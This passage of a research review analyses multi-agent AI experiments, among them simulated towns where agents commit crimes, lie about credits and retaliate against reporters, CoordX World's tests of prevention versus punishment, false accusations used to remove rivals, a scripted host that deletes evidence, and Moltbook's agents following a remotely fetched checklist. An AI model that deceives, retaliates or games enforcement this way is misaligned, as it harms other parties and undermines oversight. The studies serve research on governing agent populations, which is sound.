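Kade committed those three crimes over 4,122 actions in the mixed town, after committing none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. Since the three crimes belong to one episode, chance alone could explain the difference. An agent that averages one such episode per 4,122 actions would have none in 1,826 actions about 64 per cent of the time. Kade also faced no arson in the Claude town. Its conduct in the mixed town looks more like retaliation than adopting a new norm, because Kade set no fires and attacked nobody else.

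The Grok agents changed much more. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly peaceful population restrained them. But the first figure covers all ten roles and the second only three: the scientist, the architect and the intelligence specialist. Anchor, which was told to create conflict, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with a Grok model, Anchor alone committed most of the crimes. The role alone cannot explain this, since the Gemini version of Anchor committed only three offences. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would be a fairer test of the population's influence.

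The blog post also suggests that mixing models may partly prevent runaway escalation, because the mixed town's results fell between the extremes. Simple averaging would produce the same pattern. If every agent had behaved like the average agent in its own model's town, the number of crimes would have been

$$3(68.3) + 3(18.3) + 2(0.2) + 2(0) \approx 260$$

and five agents would have survived. The mixed town actually had three survivors and, according to the blog post, 352 crimes. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to only 237. The mixed town therefore had either somewhat more or somewhat less crime than averaging predicts, depending on the count, and it had fewer survivors. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes, so the total depends heavily on the behaviour of two agents.

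### Making crimes impossible to commit

Akkil and colleagues conclude that developers should test models in populations like the ones they will join, since a model that is safe alone may behave differently among others. They also recommend protecting the whole system with four layers: training the models, limiting what agents can do, letting the population govern itself, and monitoring it from outside.

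The blog post particularly emphasizes limiting what agents can do. A written ban on theft works only if the model obeys it. Software can instead check every request and refuse any that fails to meet fixed conditions, whatever the agent's reasons. The town already handled voting this way, since agents could vote only in the town hall. To steal, however, an agent only had to stand close to its victim. The post calls for "formally verified safety architectures", meaning systems whose safety properties engineers have proved mathematically.

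The experiment did not test this remedy, because all five towns had the same checks. Blocking crimes would presumably have stopped the punching and arson in the Gemini town. It would probably not have saved the GPT-5-mini agents, which committed almost no crimes, or Grok agents that died with credits they could have spent. Those agents needed help recharging, which software could also provide by automatically spending a credit when energy runs out. Hyland-Wood and colleagues later added such a rule to their version.

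### One published run per town, always with ten agents

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the numbers varied but each town's overall behaviour was consistent. The published results come from one representative run per town, which is probably why Hyland-Wood and colleagues count only one run per model. Without figures from the other runs, outsiders cannot tell how many Grok agents usually die or whether a GPT-5-mini town sometimes survives.

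Every town started with ten agents, so the experiment cannot show whether population size affects the outcome, but it does show that ten agents are enough for a town to fail completely.

A fair test of a larger town would have to allow for longer prompts, since each prompt lists every other resident with their location and approximate wealth. The supply of credits would also have to grow with the population. Passing a law in a town of 100 would require the support of 70 agents instead of seven.

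Akkil and colleagues plan to vary population size in future work. They have also announced a second season with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and a version of Grok that reasons before it acts. As of early December 2026, Emergence AI does not appear to have published results from that season or from any larger town. The software that runs the town is not public, so other researchers have to rebuild it to try a larger population.

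## Enforcing rules in a rebuilt simulated town

Nothing enforced the bans on crime in the towns that Akkil and colleagues built. Hyland-Wood and colleagues at the company CoordX rebuilt the town to find out what enforcement would change. In November 2026, they published four preregistered studies of their version, CoordX World. The studies include 79 main runs, each with ten agents on the same Grok model.

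The studies compare two approaches. Prevention blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect, whatever the agent wants. Deterrence punishes the action afterwards, so it works only if the prospect of punishment changes what the agent does. (The villagers in Project Sid paid their tax without either.)

### How CoordX World handles a crime

Every game hour, each living agent takes a turn and can use any of 39 tools. Four of these are crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Without enforcement, the town's software carries out requests to use these four tools like any others.

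CoordX's own protocol adds a digital signature to each request and stores it in a record that no agent can alter. Hyland-Wood and colleagues first tested the signatures alone, while the software still carried out every crime. They then added a rule that checks each signed request before it reaches the town and refuses all four kinds of crime. A more lenient rule allows each kind of crime up to a limit. They based the limits on the number of such crimes ten Australians would suffer in three years, multiplied by 1, 10, 30 or 100.

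Under deterrence, the crime goes ahead, but a victim or witness can report it. In one version, the software decides by a random draw whether a report counts as proven. The probability of proof comes from crime statistics for New South Wales and ranges from 6.5 per cent for arson to 48.6 per cent for intimidation. In the other version, the software checks each report against the signed record and upholds every accurate one. A proven report lowers the offender's Influence, a score that sets an agent's pay. The agents' prompts included a true statement of which kind of enforcement applied.

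### A town without crime can still collapse

Study 1 ran each of seven settings three times, with each run lasting three game days. Where the rule refused all crimes, it blocked 87 attempts and no crime took place. One of the three towns under this rule still collapsed, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues define as ending with fewer than five of its ten agents alive. The agents died from lack of energy. Across the three crime-free towns, 15 of 30 agents died, compared with 18 of 30 in the towns with no enforcement.

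The three towns with no enforcement also give little support to the idea that crime causes collapse. One had 33 crimes and did not collapse. The other two collapsed, although the published averages imply that they had only four crimes in total.

Signatures alone made no clear difference. The three towns with signed records had 26 crimes in total and the three without had 37, but individual runs ranged from 0 to 33. The same number of agents survived with and without signatures. The lack of a clear difference is unsurprising, because nothing in the town used the signatures.

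No run exceeded its budgets, but in one town the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and then turned to punching. A rule that covers only the most common offence may therefore shift harm to other offences instead of stopping it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had hoped to find the level of crime at which a town becomes unstable, but they found none. The unstable towns failed because agents died or stopped voting, so the test measured the economy more than the effects of crime.

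The researchers had to adjust that economy several times. After every agent in the first two pilot runs died from lack of energy, the researchers added paid work. Before Study 2, they added automatic recharging and made crime profitable, choosing the lowest of three reward levels that produced at least ten crimes per game day. This tuning is reasonable for comparing remedies, because every remedy faces the same conditions. But the amount of crime in the town with no enforcement partly reflects the tuning, so it is not purely a finding about Grok.

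### Punishment and the agent called Anchor

In Study 2, refusal again prevented every crime, and none of the five towns that used it collapsed. Punishment did not reduce the total number of crimes. The five towns with no enforcement had 191, compared with 267 under punishment with witness reports and 260 under punishment with the signed record.

Deterrence had barely had a chance to work, however, because agents could file reports only at the police station and few made the trip. Study 3 let them report from anywhere and ran for two game days instead of three. The share of crimes reported rose to about a third. Separating Anchor, the agent with instructions to create conflict, from the other nine agents changes the picture considerably:

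| Condition | Anchor's crimes | Other agents' crimes | Reports | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Study 2, punishment, witnesses | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Study 2, punishment, signed record | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Study 3, punishment, witnesses | 126 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Study 3, punishment, signed record | 107 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In Study 3, 92 per cent of reports were proven in the record condition, compared with 42 per cent in the witness condition. That gap comes almost entirely from the design. The software never assessed testimony, so the 42 per cent reflects the odds that the researchers took from New South Wales. The three unproven reports in the record condition matched no crime.

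Making proof more certain did not stop the offenders. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, the time between an agent's turns. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run. In Study 3, offenders also made 32 attacks on agents that had reported them.

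One possible explanation is that crime still paid. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an act of intimidation gained 80 points of Influence and a proven report cost 210. With a third of crimes reported and certain proof, the expected penalty was

$$0.33 \times 1 \times 210 \approx 69$$

With witnesses it was about 34. When proof was certain, crime would have stopped benefiting offenders once agents reported more than 38 per cent of cases. But the agents do not seem to have made this calculation. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in part of Study 2, crime fell in three pairs of runs and rose in the other three.

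Anchor's instructions explain more. Its profile even mentions physical confrontations, and when other agents reported it, Anchor treated the report in its reasoning as further conflict rather than as a penalty. Anchor committed 90 per cent of the crimes in Study 2 and 86 per cent in Study 3, and received 54 of Study 3's 57 sanctions. The finding that punishment fails therefore mostly describes one agent that was following its instructions.

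The other nine agents may well have responded to deterrence. In Study 2 they committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 under punishment with witnesses and 9 under punishment with the record. Since hardly any of them were sanctioned in Study 3, the prompt's wording may have mattered more than the punishment. One prompt stated that "a reported crime is always proven", while the other said only that it might be. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. They cite *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulation of a legal society in which the prospect of harsher punishment lowered crime in single decisions.

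Anchor makes it risky to describe a town's crime rate as a property of its society, or even of its model. No condition removed Anchor or rewrote its profile, so the results don't show how much crime the other agents would commit without it. The same problem would affect any test of population size. Suppose a town of 100 agents contained one Anchor, and every agent behaved as it did in Study 2 with no enforcement. Crimes per head would fall by about 70 per cent because Anchor made up a smaller share of the population, whereas they would stay the same if the town had ten Anchors.

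Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that some agents in a shared environment may have a profile like Anchor's, because no single party controls every agent's instructions. This is a good argument for prevention, and also for sanctions that restrict an agent rather than only taking away its points. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for knowledge bases that agents maintain, recommends limiting how often an offender can act, then suspending its privileges and finally banning it. These measures restrict an agent even if it doesn't remember being punished.

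There were too few runs to establish firmly whether witnesses or the record worked better. In Study 2, the five runs with the record had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes, and the five with witnesses had 21, 68, 46, 67 and 65. A study with one run per condition could have favoured either. In Study 3, the record had fewer crimes in four of five pairs. If the two conditions were equally good, it would have fewer in at least four pairs about 19 per cent of the time. The finding of zero crimes under refusal is much firmer, because the software made the four crimes impossible.

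Refusal works only for actions that software can identify. It can block a call to the punching tool, but not a misleading message sent with an ordinary messaging tool, so it would not have stopped the lies about credits in the original Claude town. The researchers also did not measure whether such rules interfere with useful work.

### When the host is dishonest

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action, and all the agents depended on it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concede that an ordinary central log and filter could have done the same job as their protocol. Study 4 therefore divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the town.

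No crimes occurred when the host was honest, but a cheating host let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and had innocent agents punished on false reports. The signed record prevented all of this because an action took effect only after every organisation except the agent's own had approved it.

The researchers scripted the cheating, and these outcomes follow from the rules of the simulation. The agents' reactions were less predictable. Agents in the other two organisations kept filing complaints, although the host upheld none, and they never proposed removing an agent from the organisation that cheated. The study also adds to the evidence that crime and death are separate problems. The five towns with a cheating host had 71 crimes and no deaths, while seven agents died in the 15 crime-free towns.

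Study 4 is the main evidence for the protocol itself, but its three authors have an interest in the result, because two of them designed the protocol and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They preregistered each study, reported every run and published their code and data, which makes selective reporting less likely. The study was still a limited test of the protocol, because the agents had no means of attacking it and the cheating organisation never tried to block legitimate actions by refusing to approve them.

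### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Other researchers have tested rules that leave agents free to behave badly but change what they gain from it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four such mechanisms across six models and four social dilemmas. One dilemma was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each earn 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

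A contract can make cooperation the better choice. If both players agree that a defector must give the other player 2 points, cooperating always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1. A mediator makes decisions for players that delegate to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate but defect if only one does, so a player that defects instead of delegating gets 1 point rather than 2. Tewolde and colleagues had the agents propose contracts and mediators and then vote on them.

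The other two mechanisms rely on memory. Players either meet the same partner repeatedly or meet new partners whose past behaviour they can see. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average results were:

| Mechanism | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own history | 0.32 |
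| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In theory, cooperation can be rational under all four mechanisms, so the differences come from how the models handled them. Reputation worked badly partly because agents distrusted even good partners. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history.

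Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Under repeated play, mediation and contracts, the score then rose to 0.99 or higher. In the large resource games, by contrast, imitation spread selfish strategies. The simulated population could represent any number of users, but each game had only two or three players, so a player's choice still had a large effect on its partners.

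Contracts did much worse in a marketplace. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents produce and trade three goods. Each agent could make only one good. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 scripted traders that always cheated.

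| Mechanism | How it works | Average total earned by the original agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes the trade if both sides delegate | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents cut links to cheats and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Software warns, fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can warn one another | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A trader that breaks a contract pays the victim 6 points | 1,130 |
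| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 1,105 |
| Court | A complaint costs 1 point, and a guilty trader pays 5 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

The market never collapsed, even with no mechanism beyond communication. Earnings in the last 50 rounds were only 11 per cent lower than in the first 50, although nearly half the traders were cheats by then. The agents could already see how each partner had behaved in earlier trades, so contracts could add less than in a single game between strangers. Contracts also cut the number of trades in the whole run to 2,717, from 12,563 under communication alone. Agents rejected or ignored many contracts and broke 21 per cent of those that came due.

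Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment. Mediation fits that description, since neither side can cheat once both have delegated to the mediator. But mediation is also free to use, whereas agents had to pay to enforce the rules through the court and the sanctions, so the ranking may reflect the cost of enforcement as much as its timing. The regulator also punished traders after the fact, but those it protected paid nothing, and it did better than communication alone.

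Each mechanism also had only one run, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. When Ng and Shen replaced the scripted cheats with saboteurs driven by a language model, the first version accidentally raised the other agents' earnings by 14 per cent. The most effective version lowered them by 13 per cent, partly by telling agents that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else, a claim the agents could not check.

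Reputation seems to help more when agents can use it to leave a bad partner. In the marketplace, reputation scores alone did slightly worse than communication, but scores combined with a choice of partners did better. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) also reports lasting cooperation when agents could form clusters with reputable partners and isolate the rest.

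### When agents have to pay for enforcement

Punishment by other agents creates a second social dilemma. Everyone benefits when an agent punishes a cheat, but only the punisher makes a sacrifice, so each agent does best by leaving the punishment to others. Ng and Shen say this is why sanctions that require such a sacrifice came last.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Agents in either group could contribute up to 20 tokens to a shared project. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend a token to take three from another member or to give that member one. Llama 3.3 70B agents chose the group with sanctions more than 99 per cent of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. Agents using the reasoning model o1-mini chose it only 28 per cent of the time and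 contributed 5.4 tokens on average.

Reasoning models do not always avoid enforcement. At its medium reasoning setting, o3-mini chose the group with sanctions every time but contributed only 11.1 tokens. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer experiments by Tewolde and colleagues found that models without reasoning also defected when no mechanism was in place. In the earlier study, every model used rewards more than punishments, whereas people in a comparable experiment used punishments more. The agents' cooperation therefore provides little evidence that punishment sustained it.

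The effect of costly punishment also depends on the model. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a donor game, in which an agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice as much. After each game, the more successful half of the 12 agents survived, and new agents learned from their strategies. In one version, donors could also give up resources to destroy twice as much of a partner's. This option helped populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, hurt those of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and made little difference to those of GPT-4o agents. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and wasted resources doing so. Claude agents punished in only 0.06 per cent, so any benefit must have come mainly from the threat of punishment, or from chance variation among the five runs.

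*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no gain in cooperation from costly punishment at any model size tested. At three sizes, agents that contributed more to the group were punished more, but the pattern was not consistent across sizes.

Agents may also avoid writing penalties into their own laws. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), an outside optimiser searched for good rules in a public goods game and arrived at a rule that agents should spend a token to punish anyone who contributed too little. Agents that debated their own rules preferred to set minimum contributions. Under one of their laws, the system would automatically deduct any shortfall, but the simulation had no software that did this.

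### Enforcement in larger populations

None of these mechanisms has been tested with hundreds of interacting agents. CoordX World always had ten agents, and the other experiments above ranged from two or three players to the marketplace's 34 traders. Ng and Shen added only cheats to the marketplace, so even that experiment does not separate the effect of a larger population from the effect of adding cheats.

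*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) reports the largest test, a simulation of up to 64 agents competing for users' votes as marketers or chatbots. Half the agents behaved badly, because of either their prompts or training on unrelated material such as bad medical advice. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version a single report removed the accused. The badly behaved agents used reports to remove competitors, including agents that had done nothing wrong. The rate of false reports did not differ significantly among populations of 16, 32 and 64.

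Ye and Steinhardt's most reliable remedy was to give less weight to agents that had made false reports before. An agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports has the reliability score

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

where *k* sets the severity of the penalty. With *k* = 3, a new agent starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.33 after one false report and 0.17 after two. The software checks an accusation only when the combined scores of the accusers reach 0.67, so a habitual liar soon cannot trigger a check alone. A small language model then decides whether the accused broke the rules. This method came first or second among five in 11 of 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. The comparison between population sizes covered only false reporting under the simplest version, so it does not show whether the remedy works equally well as groups grow.

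Some mechanisms should be easier to use in larger populations than others. A filter that blocks forbidden actions makes one check per action, whatever the population size, and a mediator handles each trade separately. Reputation becomes harder to use because, as Vallinder and Hughes point out, agents in a larger population are less likely to know a new partner's history. A contract that needs everyone's consent also becomes less likely to be accepted as the group grows. If each agent independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting, a group of three agrees 97 per cent of the time, but a group of 64 agrees only 53 per cent of the time.

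CoordX's shared record requires every other organisation to approve each action, so the number of approvals grows with the number of organisations, even if the number of agents stays the same. With three organisations, as in Study 4, each action needs two approvals. With 100 organisations, it would need 99, and any one of those organisations could block it.

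## Moltbook: a social network of AI agents

Moltbook is a website that opened in January 2026. Its users are meant to be AI agents, with people only watching. Nobody designed its population, whereas researchers chose the model, tools and rules for the ten agents in each CoordX town. The site works like the discussion site Reddit. Users write posts in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. The votes an agent receives count toward its karma, a public score.

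*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented by 6 October 2026. These agents had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Some studies of this activity find patterns much like those of human communities, while others find almost no real conversation.

### A checklist every half hour

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works in the background on its owner's computer. An owner adds Moltbook by installing a "skill", which is a text file of instructions. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), these instructions have the agent add a step to its heartbeat, a list of recurring tasks that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. In that step, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, looking at the feed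 and perhaps commenting or writing a post. Registering an agent takes a single request to the server, and a person then confirms it by email and with a post on X.

Agents earn nothing by taking part in Moltbook. They participate because their context contains instructions for doing so, along with encouragement such as "be the friend who shows up".

Researchers disagree about what an agent remembers between visits. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents with no persistent memory across sessions, but Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, list memory among Moltbook's distinguishing features. What an agent remembers may depend on how its owner has set up OpenClaw. The question matters because an agent that remembers nothing of its neighbours cannot change in response to them.

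### Agents, scripts and people

People are expected to steer Moltbook by writing their agents' instructions, but they can also pose as agents. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that an unsecured database made this easy, and that people staged one of the site's most famous posts, in which an agent seemed to rally others to invent a secret language. De Marzo and colleagues argue, however, that there is far too much activity for people to be controlling individual interactions. Both can be true, since a few staged posts may attract most of the publicity while software produces nearly everything else.

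The number of people behind the agents is also in dispute. De Marzo and colleagues cite the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at 106,916 X accounts linked to agents and found that 99.99 per cent were linked to only one. They conclude that there were no bot farms, but one person could have opened many of the accounts. The median account had no followers, and 71 per cent had neither a picture nor a description, which is consistent with accounts opened just to register agents.

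Some accounts are probably simple scripts rather than agents. The busiest account still active in early March had made 58,995 posts and comments. The median gap between them was 0.012 seconds, too short for a model to have written each one in turn.

Much of the text is not conversation either. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected the first month's activity of 148,000 agents and found that 57 per cent of posts were token-minting messages, short lines of code used to claim units of a currency traded on Moltbook. On 9 February, accounts published 356,389 of them, 96 per cent of that day's posts. These messages affect several of the findings below.

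### Curves that resemble Reddit's

De Marzo and colleagues, two of whom also ran the agreement experiments with "k" and "z", asked whether Moltbook's overall statistics look human. One test concerns how unequally posts attract comments. On many platforms, the share of posts with more than *x* comments falls roughly as

$$P(X > x) \propto x^{-(\alpha - 1)}$$

A low α means that huge discussions are relatively common. On Moltbook α was 2.22, so posts with more than 1,000 comments were about a seventeenth as common as posts with more than 100. On Reddit, where α is 1.7 to 1.9, they would be a fifth to an eighth as common. (A different curve, the lognormal, fits Moltbook's full eight months better, so the comparison is approximate.)

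Another test measures how fast attention fades, using the percentage growth in a post's comment count each half hour. This growth rate fell with the post's age *t* roughly as *t*^(−1.23), compared with *t*^(−1) on Twitter. At ten hours, the rate was about 6 per cent of its level at one hour, while Twitter's pattern would give 10 per cent.

On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it had only about six times as many. Upvotes on Moltbook grew as the number of comments to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues checked whether downvotes, the author's standing, the post's age or contentious content could explain the difference, but none did, and the cause remains unknown.

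The similarities don't require agents to understand one another. De Marzo and colleagues attribute them to agents following majorities and favouring popular content, much as the agents in the song-chart experiment did. A crude program that left stock remarks under the top posts in the feed might produce similar curves. The researchers also removed 33,578 posts flooded by spam bots before the analysis. These posts were under 1 per cent of the total but held about half of all the stored comments, so the human-like curves describe only the data that remained.

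### A steady average made of varied posts

To study what the posts were about, Li and colleagues converted each post into a vector, a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. They averaged each day's vectors and compared the averages of different days using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. After the initial burst of growth, the similarity between daily averages stayed close to 1, although individual posts remained unlike one another.

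These results fit together mathematically. If every post's vector has length 1, and *c* is the average vector for a day, the average similarity between posts from days *i* and *j* is

$$S_{\text{posts}}(i,j) = \lVert c_i \rVert \, \lVert c_j \rVert \, S_{\text{averages}}(i,j)$$

Averaging vectors that point in many directions gives a short vector. Varied posts therefore have low similarity to one another even when the daily averages point the same way.

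Li and colleagues interpret this as a society in dynamic equilibrium, but agents that ignored one another would produce it too. Suppose every post comes independently from the same fixed mix of topics, and the average similarity between posts is 0.16. The averages for two days would then have a similarity of about 0.66 with 10 posts a day, and 0.9995 with 10,000. Some of the rapid settling may therefore come from the growing number of posts, just as averaging steadied the simulation of a billion agents.

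The variety is also hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' data. On a day when 96 per cent of posts are minting messages, posts should be very similar to each other, so the two datasets probably differ in what they include.

### Drifting from a persona

Many agents have a persona, a short public description of their interests. Feng and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each persona and what its agent wrote. For a baseline, they paired personas at random with other agents' writing and found the score that only 5 per cent of these pairs exceeded. When compared with their own author's persona, 5.8 per cent of posts and 11.0 per cent of comments exceeded that score, so posts did barely better than chance.

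The match also weakened with time. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Because a running average includes the earlier writing, the later writing must have drifted further than this drop suggests. The median for random pairs was 0.491, so by the end of the week a typical agent's output was about as close to another agent's persona as to its own.

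The cause of the drift is less clear. Feng and colleagues compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. Average similarity to the persona fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71 per cent of the 9,214 agents moved away from their personas. The researchers take this as a response to social reward. However, similarity was falling anyway, so posts after almost any date would probably match the persona less well than those before it. Agents that joined the minting wave would also show a sharp fall, because minting posts are lines of code and don't resemble any persona.

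Li and colleagues tested the effect of votes more carefully. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. Then they checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the successful ones and away from the failures:

$$\text{net progress} = \Delta_{\text{bottom}} - \Delta_{\text{top}}$$

Each Δ is the change in distance from that group of posts, so a positive result means the agent moved in the rewarded direction. The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. A similar test compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on a post. Its later posts were no more similar to that post than chance would predict.

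The measurements in the two studies are compatible, because an agent could drift from its persona without moving towards what others reward. Li and colleagues' conclusion about votes is the more convincing of the two because of the shuffled baseline. But agents may have never received the feedback, rather than ignored it. Until about 1 March, the checklist did not include looking for replies to their own posts.

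Li and colleagues also looked for leaders by ranking agents each day with PageRank, which gives high scores to agents that attract attention from other high-scoring agents. Fewer than ten stood out on any day, and their identities kept changing. When the researchers asked on Moltbook who the influential users were, the replies reached no consensus and often relied on invented references.

### Comments without conversation

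Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. They counted a link from one agent to another if the first had commented on the second, and found that only 3.3 per cent of links were returned. The figure in Feng and colleagues' dataset is similar, at 2.9 per cent. Zerhoudi and colleagues contrast their figure with 22 per cent on Twitter, but the Twitter figure measures follows, which last longer than comments and take less effort to return.

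Other evidence supports this. Among posts that received comments, 91.4 per cent of authors never commented in their own thread, and the median first comment arrived after 55 seconds. In 85.6 per cent of threads, no comment received a reply. This last figure probably exaggerates the lack of conversation, because the data collection missed some nested replies and many threads had too few comments to develop. De Marzo and colleagues looked only at discussions with 25 or more comments and found that in 13 per cent of them, no comment received a reply. Even in these larger discussions, the longest chain of replies was typically three comments deep, and discussions with more comments were wider but not much deeper.

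A classifier trained on human debates labelled 64.6 per cent of comments as having no argumentative connection to the posts they answered. It marked nearly all the rest as supporting the post, and only 0.01 per cent as disagreeing. The classifier may work badly on agents' prose, but real debate could hardly produce so little disagreement.

Votes gave readers almost no guidance on the quality of comments, because 97.3 per cent of comments had no upvotes. Among posts, length had a correlation of just 0.06 with upvotes, although length is a poor measure of quality. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, which is stronger evidence that votes did not track quality.

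To measure topical coherence, Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and calculated each community's entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{13} p_k \log p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of posts on topic *k*. Entropy is zero if all posts are on the same topic and highest if all topics are equally common. Of 863 communities with enough posts, 798 had high entropy and 12 were clearly focused. Posts in the chess community covered a wide range of topics, but not chess. In the median community, the leading topic accounted for 23 per cent of posts, three times an equal share, so the study overstates the disorder when it describes topics as appearing in roughly equal proportions.

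Feng and colleagues judge the communities more favourably. They found at least one recurring style of post in 69 per cent of the larger ones, and they describe agents as enforcing local norms by objecting to minting messages. One agent complained, "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". But a recurring style does not show that a community has a subject, and the objections had little visible effect. Feng and colleagues counted 305 complaints, compared with roughly 597,000 minting messages.

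### Did growth break Moltbook?

Comments can have a stable distribution even if nobody answers them, so the favourable and unfavourable studies mostly don't contradict each other. Neither set shows that growth caused a collapse. Posts may have had little influence on one another from the beginning, in which case there was no working conversation that could collapse.

Moltbook's active agents peaked at nearly 124,000 a week during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying the site, and Moltbook's founders joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). By early October, only a few tens of new agents were joining each day, although the site still gained about 10,000 posts daily.

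A lasting loss of members can count as collapse, but agents on Moltbook stop because their owners switch them off, remove the skill or lose interest, not because they starve, as agents did in Emergence World. None of these studies measured which of these reasons applied. The remaining agents behaved much as before. De Marzo and colleagues compared posts from seven months, February to August, and found that attention to posts faded along nearly the same curve in each month, although the active population had shrunk enormously. The comparison was uncontrolled, but there was no sign in it that the pattern depends on population size.

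The share of posts with any comment did fall sharply as the site grew, from 90.1 per cent in the week before 5 February to 32.0 per cent in the week after. Moltbook had just shortened the heartbeat interval from four hours to 30 minutes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that posts grew faster than comments. Minting messages also flooded the site on 9 February, which would have lowered the share even if agents had commented on ordinary posts as much as before.

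### Limits, checks and written advice

Every agent on Moltbook downloads the same checklist, so whoever edits it can influence the whole population within half an hour. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to identify six changes, then compared activity before and after each one.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
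| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with comments fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day | First-day actions per agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Instruction not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community | Such posts fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160%, and the spam rate from 8.3% to 15.6% |
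| About 1 March | New checklist: answer replies first, upvote, don't post merely because time has passed | Posts fell by 48% |

They conclude that hard constraints change behaviour overnight, while soft guidance has little effect until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. For example, agents rarely upvoted good posts, even though the files had long recommended it.

The distinction is sensible, but the headline figures are weaker evidence for it than they appear. After the limits on new agents took effect, new agents still averaged 3.6 posts on their first day, above the supposed maximum of three, so some of them exceeded it. Their comments fell from about 29 each to 0.4, a much larger drop than a limit of 20 would require. The minting wave began the next day, and a rush of new accounts that only minted tokens would explain both numbers.

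The study counts the cryptocurrency rule as a hard filter, but the rule was a sentence in the skill file. The number of cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83 per cent, while their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. This implies that total posting there dropped by about 80 per cent at the same time, so most of the fall in cryptocurrency posts was part of a general decline. After 25 February, their share rebounded to 53 per cent.

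The March checklist is also evidence against the conclusion in another way. Posts fell sharply after a written request that no limit enforced. Answering replies became the top item on the list, yet the share of threads in which authors took part went from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. The share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. The data cover only four days after the change, so they are weak evidence about lasting effects.

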